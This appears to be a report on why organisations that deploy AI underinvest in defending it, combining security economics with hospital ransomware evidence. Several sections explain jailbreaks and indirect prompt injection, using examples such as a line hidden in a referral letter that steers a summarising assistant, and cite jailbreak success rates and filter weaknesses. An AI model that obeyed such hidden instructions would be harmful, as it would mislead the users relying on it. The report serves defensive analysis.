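# Why organisations that deploy AI underinvest in defending it against attack

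## Attacks on AI systems and the organisations that deploy them

Hospitals, banks, shops and public agencies use AI models to summarise records, answer customers and sort applications. Few train their own models. Most buy access to one, usually inside a finished product, and provide it to their staff or the public. Anyone who can type to such a model, or place text where the model will read it, can try to make it misbehave, and some people do. The organisations that put these models to use, called deployers, have to pay for part of the defence, and there are reasons to suspect that they spend less than they should. Judging whether they do requires some economics and a clear idea of what the attacks are, who can do something about them, and how well the best models now resist them.

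### Robustness, accuracy and ordinary security

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), catalogues the known attacks and defences and provides a standard vocabulary for the subject.

Accuracy describes a system's average-case performance, and robustness describes its worst-case performance. A model that reads discharge letters and lists the patient's medicines correctly 99 times in 100 has good accuracy, but an attacker will look for the kind of letter it gets wrong and send that kind. Systems that engineers tune for accuracy alone tend to do worse under attack, and tuning for robustness can reduce accuracy somewhat.

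Reliability is how well a system handles the problems of ordinary use, such as typing errors, blurred scans and patients who share a name. A hospital can measure it by running the system for a few months and counting the errors. This method works badly for robustness to attack, because a year without an incident may mean that the system resists attack or only that nobody has tried to attack it. The rate of incidents can also change suddenly if somebody publishes a method that works.

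Conventional IT security protects machines, networks and accounts. It typically fails because of stolen passwords or servers that nobody updated. AI systems have these problems too, but Vassilev and colleagues leave them to the existing cybersecurity literature and reserve "adversarial machine learning" for attacks that exploit the statistical way models learn from data. Someone can manipulate a hospital's chatbot without breaking into anything. They type into the text box that the hospital provides, and the firewall lets their message through like any other.

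Nobody knows how to make a model fully robust, and it may be mathematically impossible without extra assumptions. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, some input exists that will bring it out. They still see value in attacking one's own system before release, because closing off the easier routes can make an attack take more effort than most attackers will put in. Robustness is therefore a matter of degree, and an organisation can usually increase it by spending more. They deliberately don't specify how much is enough, because the tolerable level of risk depends on the use.

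### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Some attackers tamper with a model while its developer is training it, for instance by planting bad examples in the training data. A deployer can do little about that beyond choosing its supplier carefully. The attacks that reach deployers directly happen when the model is in use, and the NIST taxonomy separates them by who the attacker is.

In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user. The best-known type is the jailbreak, in which a user writes input that gets a model to do what its rules forbid. For example, a hospital website might have a chatbot that answers questions about parking and visiting hours and is instructed never to compare the hospital's doctors. A visitor could word a request so that the chatbot ranks the surgeons anyway, which would embarrass the hospital.

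In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who may never access the system directly. Suppose the same hospital has an assistant that summarises referral letters for its consultants. Someone at an outside clinic adds a line to the clinic's letter template asking any AI that reads it to praise the clinic's new car park. The next summary a consultant opens describes the patient's knee problem and also praises the car park. The attacker is the person who wrote the line, and the user is the consultant, who asked for an honest summary and did not get one. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the user is often the person harmed in this kind of attack.

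In the NIST glossary, "prompt injection" covers any attack that exploits the mixing of untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. This includes some attacks by users, which the glossary lists as direct prompt injection. From here on, this report uses "prompt injection" to mean only the indirect kind, in which instructions are hidden in ordinary content or disguised as it.

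Many of these attacks work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is meant to process in the same channel, so nothing in the format reliably marks which words are commands. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which databases treat a visitor's text as a command. They also list four goals of such attacks: putting a service out of action, corrupting its output, extracting private information, and obtaining help that the owner meant the system to refuse.

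The limerick and car park examples are trivial because those systems can only write text. Many newer products are agents, whose models can also use tools, such as a booking system or an email account, and act on the results. If the referral assistant could send messages or reorder a waiting list, a line hidden in a letter could cause it to do something that somebody would have to discover and undo.

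### Who builds the system, and where the money can go

Several organisations are usually involved in providing a hospital's AI assistant. A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the underlying model. A vendor uses the model to build a healthcare product, such as a tool that drafts clinical notes. The hospital, as deployer, buys the product, connects it to its records and gives its staff access. Sometimes the hospital builds directly on the model without a vendor.

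According to Vassilev and colleagues, this division of labour is more common in generative AI than in older predictive systems. It means that a very large number of products are built on a small number of models, so a weakness in one model can affect all the products that use it and all their users. The vendor and the deployer can also add weaknesses of their own, most obviously by connecting the model to data that an attacker would like to see.

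Money spent on defence can go to the model itself. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to give some instructions priority over others, and they pay people to attack a model before its release. A deployer cannot do much of this work, but it can choose a model whose developer has done it.

Organisations can also spend money on protecting the application around the model, with filters that check inputs and outputs, logs that somebody reads, and rules about who may have an account. Filters help a good deal, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can defeat them too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) describes an early filter system from Anthropic that cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Filters also cost money to run. The prototype needed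 about 20% more computation and refused many legitimate requests, though later versions reduced both problems. Wrong refusals can be serious in a hospital, where the person asking may be a nurse with a real question about an overdose.

The third kind of spending is on containment, which limits what the model's outputs can cause. The designer assumes that the model will eventually produce something malicious and restricts the harm that can result. The model might have access to only one patient's record at a time, choose only from a fixed list of drugs, or need a human to approve each order. How far such limits can make up for a weak model is a large, separate question, but the deployer controls most of them, because it decides which records to connect and who must approve an order. It has only partial control over the application, much of which the vendor wrote, and almost none over the model.

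### How robust current models are

The strongest models have become hard to jailbreak, though none is immune, and the gap between the strongest and the weakest is enormous.

The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a running record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Two of its benchmarks, one for chemical weapons and one for biological weapons, measure how often a single attempt gets a model to help. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, helped in 1.4% of attempts on the chemical test and 2.9% on the biological one. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon helped in 5.7% and 6.2%, respectively.

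A 2.9% success rate per attempt is small for a casual user, but attackers can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 24 tries. Real attempts are not independent, because success depends heavily on skill. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in the second half of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the competing models and broke them about 157,000 times, but all of those breaks came from 1,179 people. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, to 11.4% for the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

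FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards for several developers, found the same spread when it measured how much money an attacker would need to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. This was one test under one set of conditions. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide variety of harmful requests, which drew help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so this report did not come from a rival disputing its result.

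The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since November 2023, reached much the same view in December 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that safeguards were improving but remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* added that every system tested could be bypassed in some way and that protection varied between companies. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so finding them is becoming less laborious too.

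Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it, but in August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic among the frontier developers offered a concrete way to report one. A hospital that discovers a jailbreak in a product built on another company's model may have nowhere useful to report it.

The least protected models have almost no safeguards. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, describes attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every domain FAR.AI tested, and a public jailbreak for the previous version worked unchanged. A hospital may want a downloadable model because it can run the model on its own computers and keep patient records in the building. But the hospital then loses the filters and monitoring that a developer can add to a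 model it hosts itself, and has to supply its own. AI Frontiers also points out that attackers can practise on their own copy of an open model without risking detection or a ban.

It is uncertain how well these numbers predict the failure rate of a hospital's chatbot. Most of them concern weapons, where developers have put their heaviest defences. According to BABL AI's summary of AISI's findings, *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, weaknesses remained particularly outside such areas. Developers probably protect a hospital's own rule, such as "do not discuss doses", far less than a rule against nerve agents, so the hospital's failure rate could well be higher than 1 or 2%. However, few visitors to a hospital website have the skill or patience of someone competing in a contest for prize money.

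Some jailbreaks matter more than others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, has proposed grading them roughly as security teams already grade software flaws. The grade would depend on what the attacker gains, how widely the method works, and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The surgeon limerick would score near zero for what the attacker gains, however easy it was to produce.

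### Why hospitals are the main comparison

Direct evidence on what deployers spend to protect their AI is scarce. Hospital cybersecurity is the closest case with a long record. Criminals have attacked hospitals for years, above all with ransomware, which locks an organisation's computers until it pays. Researchers have measured the harm to patients as well as the financial losses, whereas in most industries a breach shows up mainly as costs and lost records. The law now requires US manufacturers to satisfy a regulator about security before they sell a new connected medical device. Older devices remain in use, so researchers can compare devices sold before and after the change.

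A hospital is in a similar position. It buys a device or an AI product that it did not build and whose internals it cannot repair. It pays for any external protection, and its patients bear part of the loss if that protection fails.

The comparison with devices is weaker in two places. First, patching an ordinary software flaw normally fixes it for good, but blocking one jailbreak leaves an unknown number of others. That would make AI harder to defend than the record on devices suggests. Second, criminals make money from ransomware, but it is much less obvious who would make a living from manipulating a hospital's chatbot, at least while the chatbot can only talk. If few people will ever try, a small budget for stopping them may be the right one.

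## What counts as underinvestment in security

A hospital that spends little on protecting its AI may be making a mistake, or it may have little worth protecting. Telling which requires some idea of the right amount to spend, and economists distinguish two such amounts. Spending more on security usually reduces the cost of breaches, and the private optimum is the level of spending that minimises the hospital's combined cost of security and breaches. The social optimum minimises the combined cost to everyone, including the patients whose operations the hospital has to cancel and the neighbouring hospital that takes its ambulances. The losses that fall on these other people are external costs.

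A hospital underinvests if it spends less on security than the social optimum. Even a careful, well-informed hospital will do this if it counts only its own losses, and its shortfall will be the gap between the private and social optimum. A hospital that is badly informed or short of cash may spend less than even its private optimum, which makes the shortfall larger.

### Low budgets, bad budgets and breaches

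A low budget does not prove underinvestment. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with senior executives whose companies spent from 3% to 12% of their IT budgets on cybersecurity. The company that spent 3% may be careless, or it may have less worth stealing.

A hospital can also spend the right total on the wrong things. It might buy an expensive filter for a chatbot that only discusses parking, but not monitor the agent that can reorder the waiting list. More money would not fix this misallocation, and a security standard might make it worse. Gordon and colleagues show that if a company already divides a fixed security budget well, a standard that forces a different division lowers its security.

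A breach does not prove underinvestment, because even the best level of spending leaves some risk. Gordon and colleagues studied four companies that had suffered major breaches (Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase) and found that companies in this position immediately raise their security spending by a lot. The researchers take this as a sign that the companies had been spending too little even by their own private standards. That may be right, but companies also learn from a breach how exposed they are, so the earlier budget could have been sensible given what they knew then. The case studies also found that the long-term financial damage to breached companies was usually not significant, which makes it less obvious that their shareholders would have gained from a bigger budget.

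### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb set out the standard method for working out the private optimum in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). They ask how much a company should spend to protect one set of information, such as a database of patient records. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) restates their reasoning for practitioners.

L is the money the company loses if a breach happens. The vulnerability, v, is the probability of a breach at the current level of protection, so the expected loss is vL. If a breach would cost $4 million and has a one in four chance of happening, the expected loss is $1 million.

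The company can spend an extra amount z on security, which reduces the probability of a breach from v to S(z). Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar reduces this probability, but by less than the dollar before it. Enough money can bring the probability as close to zero as the company likes, but never to zero.

The net benefit of spending z is the reduction in expected loss minus the money spent:

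[v − S(z)]L − z

This is largest at the spending level z* where

−S′(z*)L = 1

S′ is the rate at which the breach probability changes with spending. The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. If even the first dollar reduces it by less than that, the company should spend nothing extra.

So far this shows only that the optimum is below vL, since nobody should pay more than the expected loss to reduce it. To say more, Gordon and Loeb looked at two families of functions for S:

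S(z) = v/(αz + 1)^β and S(z) = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how productive the spending is. For both families, optimal spending never exceeds vL/e, or roughly 37% of the expected loss.

Less intuitively, the second family also implies that the most vulnerable assets don't always deserve the most money. Suppose a breach would cost $2 million and α is 1/100,000 per dollar. The company should spend about $279,000 if v is 0.5 and about $607,000 if v is 0.9. If v is 0.98, it should spend nothing, because each dollar spent would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

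### When the 37% ceiling holds

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) turns the 37% result into a budgeting rule for the controls on AI agents, such as human reviewers and automatic cut-offs. It recommends that an organisation spend no more on these controls than a third of the harm it expects from its agents' actions, and treats anything above that as over-insurance.

The ceiling is less general than this advice suggests. Suppose each extra dollar removes a constant share h of whatever risk remains. The breach probability is then ve^(−hz), and the condition for the optimum becomes hvLe^(−hz*) = 1. Multiplying both sides by z* gives

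z* = vL × (hz*)e^(−hz*)

For any x, xe^(−x) is at most 1/e, so the optimal spending z* cannot exceed 37% of the expected loss vL. This limit also holds if each additional dollar removes a smaller share of the remaining risk than the one before. It can fail if each additional dollar removes a larger share, as it would if the last part of a project eliminated the threat.

Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, used functions of this kind to disprove the idea that 37% was a universal limit. One example is S(z) = v(1 − z/b)^k, where b is the price of complete protection. Adjusted slightly so that the risk never quite reaches zero, functions like this meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions, and the optimal investment can come close to 50% of the expected loss. When Willemson dropped the condition that the second derivative of S be continuous,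 the optimum could come close to 100%.

The reason is clearest when k is close to 1, which means each dollar reduces the expected loss by about as much as the one before. A company with an expected loss of $1 million should then buy complete protection if it costs $950,000.

According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended the 37% ceiling from the two original families of functions to a wide range of others. A company can rely on the ceiling only if its own defences fit one of these functions. Willemson also pointed out that there was no reason to think either of the original families described any real threat. The same problem arises with AI, because a test of a single filter, such as Anthropic's early one, gives only one point on a curve, and a deployer would need to know most of the curve.

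### Adding other people's losses

The 2002 model counts only the company's own losses. In 2015 Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou added the losses a breach causes to outsiders and applied the same reasoning to the total. The socially optimal investment is then at most 37% of the total expected loss. If most of the loss falls on outsiders, this ceiling can be higher than the company's entire private expected loss, so a company could spend more than 37% of its own expected loss and still be underinvesting.

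Companies seem to leave out external costs when they decide how much to spend on security. The executives whom Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave these costs little or no consideration.

A worked example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a hospital has an AI assistant that reads referral letters and can reorder the waiting list, and suppose that

S(z) = v/(1 + αz), with α = 1/100,000 per dollar

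The first $100,000 then halves the probability of a successful attack, $200,000 cuts it to a third, and $300,000 cuts it to a quarter. These numbers are invented, but the curve belongs to Gordon and Loeb's first family. The optimum is

z* = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

or zero if this comes out negative.

If the hospital's own expected loss is $1 million, αvL is 10 and the private optimum is about $216,000. The first dollar spent on security saves the hospital about $10 and the last saves it $1. The probability of a successful attack falls to just under a third of its original value, so a hospital that has spent the right amount for itself can still easily suffer one.

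Now suppose that patients and other hospitals have an expected loss of another $3 million. The total is then $4 million, and the socially optimal spending is about $532,000. Spending that much instead of its private optimum would cost the hospital an extra $316,000 and reduce combined expected losses by about $632,000, but only about $158,000 of that saving would go to the hospital. If it cares only about its own finances, it will refuse, even if it has calculated everything correctly.

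### Four causes of low spending

External costs are one reason a hospital may spend less on security than the social optimum. Lack of money, ignorance and weak defences can also keep spending low. Changing one number at a time in the example shows the effect of each.

Suppose the hospital is short of money and approves a project only if each dollar returns at least two dollars. It then stops spending on security at about $124,000. Whether this is a mistake depends on what it does with the money it keeps. If another nurse would produce two dollars of benefit for each dollar of pay, security spending should meet the same standard, and the social optimum also falls, to about $347,000.

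Suppose instead that the hospital has enough money but believes the risk is a tenth of its true size. It thinks its expected loss is $100,000 and that the first dollar of security would save it only a dollar, so it spends nothing.

Finally, suppose the hospital understands the risk but the available defences are a tenth as productive, so that it takes $1 million to halve the probability of an attack. The hospital again spends nothing, and this time that is in its own interests. If there were no external costs, zero would be the social optimum too. With the $3 million of outside losses, however, the social optimum is $1 million, which is more than when defences worked well. Spending that much is worthwhile because halving the risk would save the hospital and outsiders $2 million in total.

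| Situation | The hospital spends | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| It counts its own losses correctly | $216,000 | $532,000 |
| Each dollar must return two | $124,000 | $532,000, or $347,000 if the money would do as much good elsewhere |
| It believes the risk is a tenth of its true size | $0 | $532,000 |
| Defences are a tenth as productive | $0 | $1,000,000 |

An outsider who sees only the budget cannot tell which cause is at work. All four of the following hospitals would spend the same $124,000 on the assistant:

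- One needs two dollars back for every dollar it spends.
- One believes its expected loss is half of the true $1 million.
- One knows that the total expected loss is $1 million, but half of it falls on patients.
- One can reach only half the risk with its defences, because the other half comes from weaknesses inside an AI model that it cannot change.

Better information about attacks would help the hospital that underestimates its risk, but not the hospital whose patients bear half the loss. That hospital already knows the risk and needs a reason to reduce it, such as liability, a legal requirement or a subsidy. The poor hospital needs money or cheaper products. The hospital with weak defences needs somebody to invent better ones or fix the AI model, and forcing it to spend more in the meantime might not make it much safer.

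Gordon and colleagues surveyed executives about which government incentives would make them spend more on security. The executives said that cost sharing, direct grants and tax breaks would do most, and that technical assistance and information sharing would do little. This could mean that ignorance is not the main problem, but it could also mean that executives prefer incentives that give them money.

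A fifth hospital could be right to spend $124,000. Suppose it bears all the losses itself and has halved the damage an attack could cause by cheaply limiting the changes the assistant can make to the waiting list. It now has less to protect. In *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, Farrow and Szanton extend the Gordon-Loeb model to cover spending that reduces the size of a loss as well as its probability. A model that left out such spending would make a hospital that relies on containment look negligent.

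### Losses that depend on how the hospital uses AI

Gordon and Loeb treat the loss as a known, fixed number. It was hard to know even before generative AI. In the survey by Gordon and colleagues, companies of every kind had trouble estimating what future breaches would cost, and finance chiefs were less confident than technology chiefs that anyone could. A tenfold error in that number was enough to take the hospital's budget from $216,000 to zero.

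The loss from an attack on an AI system also depends on what the deployer connects to it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it. Wider deployment gives attackers more ways in and increases the damage they can do. A more capable system also increases the damage if the company gives it more data and more authority to act. Choi assumes companies do this when their controls have not kept up.

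In Choi's model, the best budget for AI-specific defence is zero when the potential damage is small enough, although the company's ordinary IT security continues. Above a threshold, the best budget rises in proportion to how much AI the company deploys. The company may also protect itself by deploying less. In one numerical example that meets Choi's conditions, doubling the AI's capability lowers the best level of deployment by about 15%, and a second doubling raises it.

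So a hospital with a small security budget may have kept its AI away from anything important. Choi's formulas also imply that a hospital which ignores its patients' losses spends too little on defending each system and connects too many systems. The second error would not show up in a security budget. These conclusions depend on capability and access rising together, which Choi presents as a condition for the cases studied, not as a fact about every company.

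### Defences that come in packages

The Gordon-Loeb model uses a smooth curve, which assumes that a company can increase its security spending a dollar at a time. But a hospital often has to choose between a product with a filter and one without, so it cannot adjust its spending that finely.

This can push spending up or down. Suppose the hospital in the worked example counts only its own losses and must choose between an $800,000 package and nothing. The package would reduce its expected loss from $1 million to about $111,000, for a total cost of about $911,000, so the hospital should buy it. The $800,000 is 80% of the original expected loss, more than twice the supposed ceiling. If the only package cost more than $900,000, the hospital should buy nothing.

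Rules and certificates also create steps. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System via a Stepwise Extension* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) adapts the Gordon-Loeb model to a Japanese government scheme that will rate companies' security from three to five stars. Customers will be able to see the ratings, so a company with no stars may lose business.

In Kanai and Matsuura's simulation, a company outside the rating scheme would spend about 39,000 on security, in the model's monetary units, while a three-star rating costs 60,000, four stars 75,000 and five stars 105,000. Companies that join spend exactly the minimum for their chosen rating, because every rating requires more than they would spend for protection alone. When the price of three stars was cut to 50,000, companies joined sooner but never moved up to four, because the extra business no longer justified the larger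 increase in spending.

Kanai and Matsuura chose numbers that would make the ratings compete with each other, so their result shows what can happen but does not predict what Japanese companies will do. They also acknowledge that their method probably understates the benefit of real subsidies, which lower a company's bill without lowering its protection. Still, if AI security standards have pass marks, many deployers will probably spend just enough to pass, so their budgets will depend more on the standard than on the risk.

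### Attackers who respond

The basic Gordon-Loeb model assumes that attackers don't respond to the defence, so spending reduces the chance of a breach along a fixed curve. Of the model's assumptions, this one probably fits AI worst, because real attackers can try harder, look for a new method, go elsewhere or give up.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyses a game in which the defender moves first, investing in finding flaws before attackers do and in repairing the system faster after a break-in. The attacker sees these preparations and decides how much effort to put into searching for flaws. If the defender finds and repairs flaws quickly enough, searching is no longer worth the effort and the attacker stops.

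The defender's best choice depends on the price of finding flaws. With the paper's illustrative numbers and a fixed speed of repair, half of the attacker's opportunities end in a break-in if the defender buys nothing extra. Buying nothing extra is still the defender's best choice if an additional unit of discovery costs 2 or more. If the price is between 1 and 2, the defender should buy some protection and accept the remaining attacks. At 1.5, for instance, a third of opportunities still end in a break-in. If the price is 1 or less, the defender should buy enough to make the attacker give up.

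External costs have a large effect when the attacker can be deterred. Suppose outsiders lose three dollars for every dollar the defender loses, as in the hospital example. Full deterrence is then the social optimum at any price up to 4. At a price of 3, a defender considering only its own losses would buy nothing extra, although society would be better off if it bought enough to stop the attacks completely. The gap in the worked example was between $216,000 and $532,000, but with a deterrable attacker it can be between buying nothing extra and stopping the attacks.

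Majumdar and Chavan also show why the productivity of AI defence is hard to guess. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and testers find one at random in each round, including ones they have already fixed. If each repair fixes only one flaw, fixing them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the flaws fall into ten families of 100 and each repair fixes a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds. A deployer that blocks individual jailbreaks in its own filter is closer to the slow case, and a developer that fixes an underlying weakness may be closer to the fast one.

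Both figures assume that repairs work, that later updates don't undo them, and that the list of flaws is fixed. If the list keeps growing because the AI accepts longer documents or gains new tools, testers can eventually fix any particular flaw, but there may always be others they haven't fixed yet.

A model with a single defender and a single attacker leaves out the other possible targets. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) starts from a model in which attackers use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to wear down existing defences. This reduces to the Gordon-Loeb model if attackers do not respond, but Bono finds that the optimal investment is higher when they do.

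Bono then considers attackers who choose among many organisations. If one hospital strengthens its defences and a criminal group attacks another hospital instead, the first gains at the second's expense. Hospitals competing to avoid being the best target could together spend too much on private defence, the reverse of the usual worry about underinvestment. They would still spend too little on sharing warnings, because a hospital that reports an attack helps all the others and receives only a small part of the benefit. Bono offers this as an economic argument extending the model and has not derived it formally for many defenders.

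Whether private spending is too high or too low therefore depends partly on how attackers pick their targets. A ransomware group that studies hospitals one by one can easily move on if one is well defended. Somebody who posts a jailbreak online, or hides an instruction in a widely used letter template, has not chosen a target, so a hospital that blocks the attack does not divert it to another. The hospital may even help others if it tells them what it blocked.

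## Hospital security spending and the cost of ransomware

Applying these models to a real organisation requires knowing what it spends on security, what a successful attack costs, and how much of that cost falls on other people. For ransomware attacks on hospitals, the figures on harm to patients are fairly good, but those on budgets and who bears the costs are rougher.

### What hospitals spend

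The usual source on security budgets is a regular survey by HIMSS, an association for health IT professionals. In November and December 2024, HIMSS (2025) surveyed 273 people with at least some responsibility for an organisation's cybersecurity. It asked what share of the IT budget went to security and compared the answers with those from earlier years, though it gives no figures for 2022.

| Share of IT budget spent on cybersecurity | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
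|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| 1–2% | 9% | 18% | 18% | 10% | 7% |
| 3–6% | 25% | 24% | 22% | 13% | 19% |
| 7–10% | 11% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 14% |
| More than 10% | 10% | 6% | 11% | 21% | 16% |
| No fixed share | 26% | 23% | 24% | 19% | 20% |
| Did not know | 18% | 18% | 10% | 19% | 23% |

HIMSS concludes that healthcare organisations have traditionally given cybersecurity 6% or less of their IT budgets. That was a fair description until 2021 but is now somewhat out of date. Among respondents who knew the share and whose employers had a fixed one, between 61% and 73% reported 6% or less in 2019, 2020 and 2021, compared with 42% in 2023 and 47% in 2024.

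It is hard to say how much hospitals' budgets rose, because only half of the 2024 respondents worked for healthcare providers. Another 18% worked for vendors and 13% for consulting firms, which may spend differently. Also, 43% could not give a share, either because their employer had no fixed one or because they did not know it. Executives generally knew the figure and more junior staff often did not, so the 23% who did not know probably reflect who answered the survey more than how carefully hospitals budget.

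Even an accurate figure for the share of a hospital's IT budget spent on security would be weak evidence of underinvestment. A hospital that spends $1 million of a $20 million IT budget on security has a share of 5%. If a new records system raises the IT budget to $25 million, the share drops to 4%, even though security spending hasn't changed. The share also leaves out security that is included in the price of other products. The companies that Gordon and colleagues interviewed in 2015 spent 3% to 12% of their IT budgets on security, so hospitals don't look very unusual.

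The optimal security budget depends on how much harm another dollar would prevent. HIMSS came closer to measuring this with another question, which asked respondents who expected a larger security budget in 2025 what the increase would do. Of these, 57% reported significant improvements to tools, 47% to policies and 31% to staffing, while only 3% said the money would maintain what they had. This suggests that hospitals had gone without useful improvements. But security staff are not neutral judges of whether security deserves more money, and HIMSS did not ask them what else the hospital could have done with it.

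### Whether ransomware kills patients

During a ransomware attack, a hospital may lose access to its records, scans and test results, and its staff go back to paper. The University of Vermont Health Network was attacked in October 2020 after an employee opened a file emailed from a homeowners' association that criminals had hacked. According to The Star's *Ransomware attacks on US hospitals put patients at risk* (2022), the network had to cancel surgery, postpone mammograms and delay some patients' cancer treatment.

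A ransomware attack on a hospital does not necessarily kill patients. Health economists have found considerable overtreatment in hospitals, so a week with less treatment could be harmless. Any harm is also difficult to measure. Jeff Tully, who studies these attacks at the University of California San Diego, told Michigan Public (2023) that an attack can damage the systems hospitals use to track patients' care.

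*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) reports that the only previously published data on patient outcomes during ransomware attacks came from the 2017 WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients per day. It did not find a difference in mortality, as Dameff and colleagues note, but WannaCry lasted less than 24 hours and the hospitals recovered fairly quickly.

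The best evidence now comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which uses billing records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The method is clearest in an earlier draft (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay). The researchers first built a database of attacks by combining a security company's monitoring data with the breach reports that healthcare organisations must file with the government. They also searched news coverage for signs of disruption, such as diverted ambulances. The database lists 374 attacks on US healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021, and 74 of these affected a total of 163 hospitals.

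The researchers then compared the attacked hospitals with two other groups. The first was hospitals in the same state but a different local market, so that patients who left an attacked hospital for a nearby one would not distort the comparison. The second was hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later. This second group is useful because its hospitals are also the kind that get attacked, and the researchers found nothing in a hospital's recent admissions, revenue or death rate that predicted when it would be attacked.

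Neprash and colleagues found that the number of patients fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. In the draft, they also report that ambulances brought 26% fewer patients to the emergency room that first week, and that outpatient revenue from imaging fell by 44%.

The main estimate covers patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, because a hospital that turns away ambulances treats a different mix of patients. The researchers compared these patients' death rate with that of patients admitted in the previous five weeks who had gone home or died before the attack started. Patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already left. This is equally true at hospitals with no attack, so the researchers measured the same gap there and subtracted it.

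The remaining increase in the death rate was 1.27 percentage points when Neprash and colleagues used matched hospitals in the same state for comparison, and 1.40 points when they used hospitals attacked later. The average death rates in the two samples were 3.74% and 3.64%, so the relative increases were 34% and 38%. The attack led to roughly one extra death for every 70 to 80 Medicare patients who were in the hospital when it began.

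The result held up fairly well when the researchers varied the method. With no adjustment for patients' age, illnesses or type of admission, the estimates were 1.18 and 1.36 points. Excluding two attacks that had hit many hospitals at once gave estimates of 1.15 and 1.26 points, although the first was significant only at the 10% level. But the standard errors imply wide 95% confidence intervals for the main estimates, about 0.4 to 2.1 points and 0.5 to 2.3 points, so the true relative increase could be as small as a tenth or as large as three fifths.

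The estimate also grew between drafts. When the work first appeared in October 2023, the reported increase was 20–35%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ransomware attacks might increase in-hospital mortality by up to 35%*. In the draft by McGlave and colleagues, the comparison with hospitals in the same state gave an increase of only 0.77 percentage points, or 21%, with a p-value of 0.07, while the comparison with hospitals attacked later gave 1.2 points, or 36%. The published version replaced the full set of same-state hospitals with a matched subset, and the lower estimate rose to 1.27 points. Matching is reasonable, and every version found an increase, but its exact size should be treated with some caution because it changed so much with the choice of comparison group.

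I would put more weight on a different finding in the draft, which is that deaths within 30 days did not rise.

This could mean that some of the patients who died in hospital would otherwise have died soon after going home. Or the longer measure may be too noisy to show the effect, because many more patients die over a month for unrelated reasons. If the first explanation is right, patients lost fewer years of life to the attacks than the headline figure suggests.

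Other results in the draft look more like a real effect of losing the computers. In the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, deaths rose by 1.28 to 1.87 points, more than in the average attack. Deaths among Black patients rose by 2.20 to 2.27 points. The data cover only traditional Medicare patients, so they leave out younger people and everyone with private insurance. They include deaths but not slower recoveries or missed diagnoses.

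These percentages represent a small number of deaths. The researchers estimate that 42 to 67 Medicare patients died because of ransomware attacks over the six years (SecureWorld, 2024). Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in a hospital is still very unlikely, but that it becomes more likely for patients who are there during an attack.

### Neighbouring hospitals and rural patients

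Most patients whom a hospital turns away go elsewhere. In a draft paper, McGlave and colleagues found no fall in emergency visits across the local market, which means nearby hospitals took in nearly all the patients the attacked hospital lost.

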